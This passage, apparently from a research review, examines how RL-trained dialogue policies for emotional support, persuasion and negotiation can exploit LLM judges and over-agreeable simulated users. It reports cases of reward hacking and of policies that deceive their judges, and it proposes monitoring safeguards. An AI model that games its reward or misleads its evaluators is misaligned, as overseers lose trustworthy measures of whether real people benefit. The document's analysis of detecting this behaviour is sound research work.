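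The human evaluation doesn't settle the question because it tested DPDP's trained policy without the search. Three annotators compared 50 support conversations from this policy with PPDPP's and preferred DPDP's overall. He and colleagues attribute this to DPDP's tendency to give advice where PPDPP expressed empathy. The researchers also acknowledge that the judge sometimes misread the patient's state and ended treatment too early, and they call success in two turns "clearly unrealistic".

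The lenient threshold and the easy patient probably explain most of the 99%. Some false completions certainly occurred, but nobody counted them, so the share that the search found by exploiting the judge is unknown. Measuring it would require human labels on conversations that continue past the judge's first "success".

### The simulated user as a second weak point

A judge can classify a transcript correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour if the simulated user is too agreeable. If a simulated patient says they feel much better after one kind sentence, the transcript supports the conclusion that the dialogue reached its goal. A more accurate judge wouldn't help, because the false evidence is in the transcript.

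Comparisons with real people suggest that simulated users are often too easy to work with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model users with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people, and the simulated users gave more positive feedback. This makes the problem worse for systems such as GDP-Zero, in which the simulated user also supplies the score.

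Changing the simulated user can matter as much as changing the agent. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing one Claude model with another as the simulated user changed the success rate of the same GPT-4o agent by nearly nine percentage points. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines how the simulator used in training affects an assistant's ability to work with people.

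In *Strength Lies in Differences!*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested PPDPP against 300 simulated users with different personalities and decision-making styles. The prompts also gave these users ways to resist, such as questioning the charity's honesty or saying they had their own children to support. PPDPP's deal rate ranged from 31% with neurotic users to 78% with users who had a "behavioural" decision-making style. Its success rate in persuasion ranged from 12% to 53%.

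The researchers' own system, TRIP, trains with 40 varied users instead of one. It also uses a language model to predict what the user wants and may do next, and gives those predictions to the policy. The researchers removed each part in turn to see which mattered.

| | Deal rate | Sale-to-list ratio | Persuasion success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPDPP | 58.6% | 0.31 | 32.3% |
| TRIP with one training user | 57.7% | 0.35 | 44.0% |
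| TRIP without guesses about the user | 69.9% | 0.39 | 51.3% |
| Full TRIP | 68.9% | 0.41 | 55.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from training with varied users. Training with a single user lowered the deal rate and the persuasion rate by about 11 points each. Removing the guesses barely changed the deal rate and lowered the persuasion rate by 4 points. PPDPP's negotiation results also began to decline after about 600 practice conversations with its one user, as one would expect if the policy had adapted too closely to that user.

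These tests favour TRIP somewhat, because its training users resemble the test users. But TRIP also did better than PPDPP and plain ChatGPT with real people. PPDPP did not consistently beat plain ChatGPT with real people, so success against one simulated user was a poor guide to success with people. In negotiation, for example, PPDPP made more deals but took more turns.

*Simulating Before Planning* found similar gaps with personalities designed for each task. In emotional support, PPDPP succeeded with 92.4% of patients who were open to suggestions and 56.3% of conservative ones. In persuasion, it succeeded with 82.5% of compassionate users and 35.0% of dismissive ones, while the user's income changed the success rate by only 2.5 points. Annotators found that the simulated users matched their assigned traits in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the trait. This shows that the model followed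 its instructions, but real conservative patients may behave differently.

UDP's training is supposed to focus on the difficult personalities by changing how often each one appears. But the printed formula makes a personality more common after a success and less common after a failure, which would focus training on the easy ones. The signs are probably reversed by mistake.

A designer can test whether a simulated user is too agreeable by giving it arguments of different strengths at the same point in a conversation. In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, the simulated user tracks its beliefs, wishes, intentions and emotions, and rules limit how they may change. As the support went from weak to specific and practical, the average change in the simulated patient rose from 0.60 to 1.55 on a scale of 0 to 3. Simulated users that relied on a prompt alone responded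 less to the difference. Because a language model did the scoring, the test shows only that the simulated user reacts to better arguments, and a comparison with real patients would still be necessary.

### When one judge trains and tests

When the same judge is used to train and test a policy, as in PPDPP, the policy can exploit the judge's errors, and the reported success rate can rise even as fewer patients benefit. Suppose a policy helps 70 of 100 patients before training, and the judge accepts all of those plus 5 of the 30 failures, for a reported success rate of 75%. After training, the policy helps only 65, but the judge accepts all of those plus 20 of the 35 failures, so the reported rate rises to 85%. Correcting this rate with error rates measured before training would not reveal the decline, because the judge's specificity, the share of failures it rejects, has fallen from 83% to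 43%.

New test cases can show whether a policy has merely memorized its training cases, but they don't solve the problem of a policy exploiting the judge, because a trick that fools the judge will often work on new cases too. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that the reward on held-out questions rose along with the training reward, which is evidence against memorization. The paper acknowledges that it hasn't yet measured how well the judge agrees with people or with other judges.

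The problem can also remain when the judge and the simulated user have different prompts. In the study whose simulated user has recorded beliefs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro both played the user and judged the outcome. As judge, it couldn't see those beliefs, but it may still interpret its own way of expressing agreement too generously. The study therefore added a blind comparison by five people. Of 27 comparisons with systems based on GPT-5.5, 13 clearly favoured the study's system and three favoured a rival. The study also calls for independent evaluators and tests with other simulated users.

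### Monitoring a training run

The most direct safeguard is a separate judge that scores the policy at regular intervals and never supplies the reward. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, its scores would have shown that training should stop at about step 240. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) likewise uses a stronger grader only for evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, but occasional checks require far fewer verdicts than training does. Scoring 130 finished conversations once at each of ten checkpoints takes 1,300 verdicts, compared with about 50,000 to train PPDPP's support policy. Even at 20 times the price, these checks would raise the cost of judging by only about half.

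The separate judge should come from a different model family, and the team should use its score to choose which version of the policy to keep. If the team also uses that score to adjust the reward or the prompts, the score gradually becomes part of the training. Running the tests with a different simulated user is also worthwhile, because the separate judge would otherwise be given the same false evidence.

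People should also label new conversations during training, because a policy may fool both judges. Reading 100 outputs was enough to expose the misleading policy that GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 had rated highly. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared its evaluation judge with three people, who rated 150 responses from different models without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The judge's agreement with the people was 0.786, close to their agreement with one another (0.807). But in some settings the judge rated responses as less harmful than the people did, so the researchers relied on it for changes over time rather than absolute levels of harm.

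A team could have annotators label dialogues that the judge marked as successful, 50 each from the beginning, middle and end of training, shuffled so that annotators can't tell which stage a dialogue came from. If they reject 5 of the early dialogues and 15 of the late ones, the difference is probably not due to chance, which would produce one that large less than 3% of the time. A rise from 5 to 8 could easily be chance, and the team would need more labels.

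Some warning signs cost almost nothing to track:

- **Shorter conversations.** DPDP's two-turn successes were a sign that the judge or the patient was too lenient. But a better policy also finishes sooner, and PPDPP's reward penalizes extra turns, so a fall in length is mainly a reason to read some transcripts.
- **Stock phrases.** Late in training, Yang and colleagues' policy wrote increasingly uniform, template-like answers. In the experiment with planted errors, exploitation usually spread quickly once it began, so a team should count which phrases and moves are becoming more common in high-scoring conversations. A change alone proves little. CSTPO's use of softening strategies in emotional support rose from 43.2% to 54.4%, and this may simply be good practice.
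- **Saturated scores.** The policies that deceived their judges in the experiment by Liu and colleagues reached almost the highest possible reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* measures how many pairs of responses to the same prompt receive identical rewards, and how many groups have no differences at all. If four conversations score 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5, three of the six pairs are tied. A rising share of ties at the top means that the policy has mastered the task or that the judge can no longer tell good conversations from bad ones.

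When the policy writes its own text, its word probabilities offer another signal. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the scoring criteria in view, then measured how probable it found the same answers with the criteria hidden:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\ell_j^{hidden} - \ell_j^{shown}\right)$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the average log-probability per token of answer $j$. When $\Delta$ is close to zero, the model writes much as it would if it could see the criteria. In all four training runs, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it never indicated when to stop. The method doesn't apply directly to PPDPP, because PPDPP's policy assigns probabilities to moves rather than words.

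Another common precaution is to limit how far the policy can drift from its starting point. Training then maximizes the reward minus a penalty:

$$J = E[v] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{start}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from those at the start of training, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The evidence for relying on this penalty is weak. Liu and colleagues found that it did not prevent reward hacking with judges that scored without reasoning. The penalty can slow changes to the policy, but it applies to useful changes as well as harmful ones.

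Blocking known tricks is also insufficient. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one trick, the policy learned a different one in at least three of four runs. Changing the reward during training has worked better. Yang and colleagues ignored a random selection of the criteria at each step, so no single trick earned a reward every time. With about half the criteria removed, Claude's average score late in training was 57.4% in science, compared with 50.4% without the change, and 30.1% in medicine, compared with 28.2%. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change. A dialogue team could try something similar by varying the wording of the judge's question between practice conversations, though none of these researchers tested that.

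PPDPP has a stronger limit because the model that writes the sentences never changes, so training can't make its language less coherent or teach it to address the judge. Training can still favour moves that lead an agreeable patient to declare success, and DPDP's search achieved its two-turn successes with the same fixed list of moves.
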